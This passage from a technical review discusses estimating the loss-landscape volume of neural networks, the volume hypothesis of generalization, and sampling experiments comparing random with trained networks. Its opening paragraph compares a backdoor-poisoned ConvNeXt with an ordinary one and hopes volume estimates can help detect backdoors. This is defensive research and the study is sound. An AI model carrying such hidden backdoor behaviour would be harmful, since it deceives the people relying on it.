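Scherlis and Belrose repeated the test with ConvNeXt. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the ordinary network's around step 30,000, as the two parts of its training began to make its performance on different data diverge. The poisoned network's volume was also smaller at the end of training when they measured the KL divergence on clean training images, which both networks classified well. They hope such estimates might eventually help detect backdoors or other hidden behaviour.

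Lower bounds on two volumes do not show which volume is larger, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The matrix P could improve the estimate more for one network than for the other, so Scherlis and Belrose also report estimates made without P. These put the two networks in the same order, but a single unusual direction dominated the estimate for the ordinary network.

### Why the full Hessian did not help

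For an exact ellipsoid, the best P is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian. Scherlis and Belrose could calculate the full Hessian of the KL divergence for the small digit classifier, and they expected it to work well. With 3,000 directions, it did hardly better than no correction. Using only the Hessian's diagonal worked much better, as did two substitutes for the diagonal that take little computation, including Adam's averages.

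They suspect that the directions with the least curvature at θ₀ are not quite the ones in which the region is longest. The ReLU network at (1, 1) shows how curvature can mislead. With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² and a cutoff of 0.01, the edge is at a distance of 0.1 along the direction (1, 1). Along (1, −1) the curvature is zero, so the Hessian predicts no edge, but there is one at 0.53. Using the full Hessian would therefore stretch this direction far too much. Using only the Hessian's diagonal would stretch both directions equally, because its two entries are equal.

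This example could explain why the full Hessian does badly, but not why its diagonal does so much better than no correction. Scherlis and Belrose leave that question open.

### The conflict with the LLC

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff ε, Pythia's estimated volume grew roughly as ε^(d/2), where d is the number of weights. ConvNeXt's grew similarly for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². An exponent of d/2 is what an ordinary minimum would give, but published estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for neural networks are lower than d/2.

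Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference may arise because the KL divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, or because the Gaussian cuts off flat directions smoothly. To test the Gaussian's effect, they propose removing it from the integral and adding a quadratic term to the cost function instead.

Neither suggestion accounts well for the ConvNeXt result. With 1,024 images and ten classes, the Fisher matrix has at most 9,216 nonzero eigenvalues, so nearly all of the 3.4 million directions have no curvature. Because the KL divergence cannot be negative, it can rise no faster than the fourth power of the distance along these directions, and each adds at most 1/4 to the exponent. For small cutoffs, the true exponent is therefore at most about d/4. The Gaussian does not raise this limit, because it gives an exactly flat direction the same width at every cutoff, which adds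 nothing to the exponent.

The estimator can give an exponent of d/2 even when the true exponent is smaller. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 weights have no effect and the others all have the same curvature, so the true exponent is 250. Almost every random direction has about half of its squared length among the weights that matter. The KL divergence along it grows as r², so the edge is at a distance proportional to √ε, and r¹⁰⁰⁰ is proportional to ε⁵⁰⁰, which gives an estimated exponent of 500. Stretching the flat directions does not change this unless it removes nearly all of the movement in the curved ones. The measured exponent may therefore reflect the directions sampled, and the actual volume may shrink much more slowly than the estimate implies.

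Scherlis and Belrose suggest Langevin sampling, which does not rely on straight lines. It would run at a series of temperatures, starting from the prior and gradually penalizing the KL divergence more. Adding up the average divergence across the temperatures gives the logarithm of a volume with a soft edge. They expect this to be much slower than their own method but possibly accurate enough to check it.

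### Measuring one distance at a time

In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) use a different sampler to find rare directions. At each distance from the trained weights, they estimate the average of exp(−100 × loss) over all directions, where the loss includes a penalty on large weights. They start with many random directions and strengthen the effect of the classification loss in stages. At each stage, they copy directions with low loss, drop those with high loss, and move the copies slightly.

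The method was tested on a perceptron, a single layer of weights for which statistical physics gives a theoretical answer in the limit of many weights. As the number of weights rose from 40 to 320, the estimates approached the theoretical curve. The straight-line estimator has not been validated this well, but the other networks used to test the new method had only about 2,500 weights.

In those networks, the average fell faster near the trained weights when examples with different labels were more closely mixed. Farther out, it fell slowly and at nearly the same rate for all the datasets. A single measure of flatness at θ₀ would not capture this change with distance. The factor exp(−100 × loss) is a soft penalty, so the "volume" can include networks that no longer solve the task. At a distance equivalent to changing every weight by 1, the weighted sample of networks classified about 60%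 of the training examples correctly for the most mixed labels, compared with about 93% for the least mixed.

### The volume hypothesis

Researchers want to measure these volumes partly because they might explain generalization. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds networks that generalize well because such networks occupy most of the volume among those that fit the training data. For two regions A and B with equally low training loss, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds of ending in one or the other as

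P(A)/P(B) = [volume of A / volume of B] × [density in A / density in B].

Density here means how much more often training ends at a point than random initialization lands there. A moderate form of the hypothesis says that the ratio of volumes matters more than the ratio of densities. The strongest form says that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form is probably false, partly because gradient descent narrows the spread of weights much faster in steep directions than in flat ones.

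A network with a small volume can still generalize well, although the small volumes of poisoned networks fit the hypothesis. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on 60 images of digits and others on all 60,000, then measured the regions in which each kept a low loss on the same 60 images. The networks trained on 60 images had much larger regions, but their test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the others. Their average distance to the edge of the region was also longer, so the result does not depend only on the volume estimator.

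A network that has fitted more examples has a smaller region, whether the extra labels are right or wrong, although wrong labels shrank it more. The poisoned-network test therefore partly measures how much a network has fitted. The result is still compatible with the volume hypothesis, because smaller regions would explain why training on 60 images never finds the better networks.

Fan and colleagues also found exceptions in modular arithmetic and a task with two-dimensional spirals, where training sometimes ended in smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. They suggest that many small regions may add up to a large total, which an estimate for a single region cannot show.

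### Does random sampling generalize as well as training?

Researchers can avoid measuring volumes by comparing trained networks with random networks that happen to fit the same data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment and recorded how each labelled a set of test examples. They compared how often training produced each labelling with the probability that random weights would produce it, given that those weights fit the training data perfectly.

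The two probabilities agreed closely for several network designs and datasets, and both were much higher for simple labellings with few errors. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize well mainly because of their design rather than because of SGD. However, they approximated the random-weight probabilities with a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

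In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. This "guess-and-check" method reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, but it works only with very few training examples. If a random network gave each of ten labels with equal probability, it would label 30 examples correctly only once in 10³⁰ attempts.

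*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) used similarly small datasets and reached a less favourable conclusion. Making networks wider improved generalization after SGD but not after random sampling, so SGD itself must have contributed to the improvement. Making networks deeper harmed generalization similarly under both methods. By contrast, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that typical random solutions did much better on test data than ordinary trained networks.

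Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, argue that such conflicts arise because the experiments used different amounts of data. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and used the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Flip a few weights at random.
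2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g/g′), where g and g′ are the current estimates for the old and new combinations of accuracies.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor above 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

Rare combinations keep low estimates, so the walk moves towards them and reaches networks that random guessing would never find. The table gives test accuracy for the basic design. "Random" means the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training data perfectly. The last column is the random networks' error rate divided by the error rate of networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set.

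| Dataset and number of examples | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap shrinks with more data, and Pakman and colleagues take this as evidence that volume matters more with larger datasets. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink anyway as both accuracies approach 100%. On digits, with 30 examples, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent. With 600, they made 2.2 times as many, so the advantage of training grew when measured by the ratio of errors. On clothing, the advantage shrank by both measures.

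Even with 600 examples, gradient descent did better in every case, so volume alone does not explain its performance there. It is unknown whether the gap would close with tens of thousands of examples and continuous weights. The longest of these runs, for a wider network and 600 digits, already took 645 hours.
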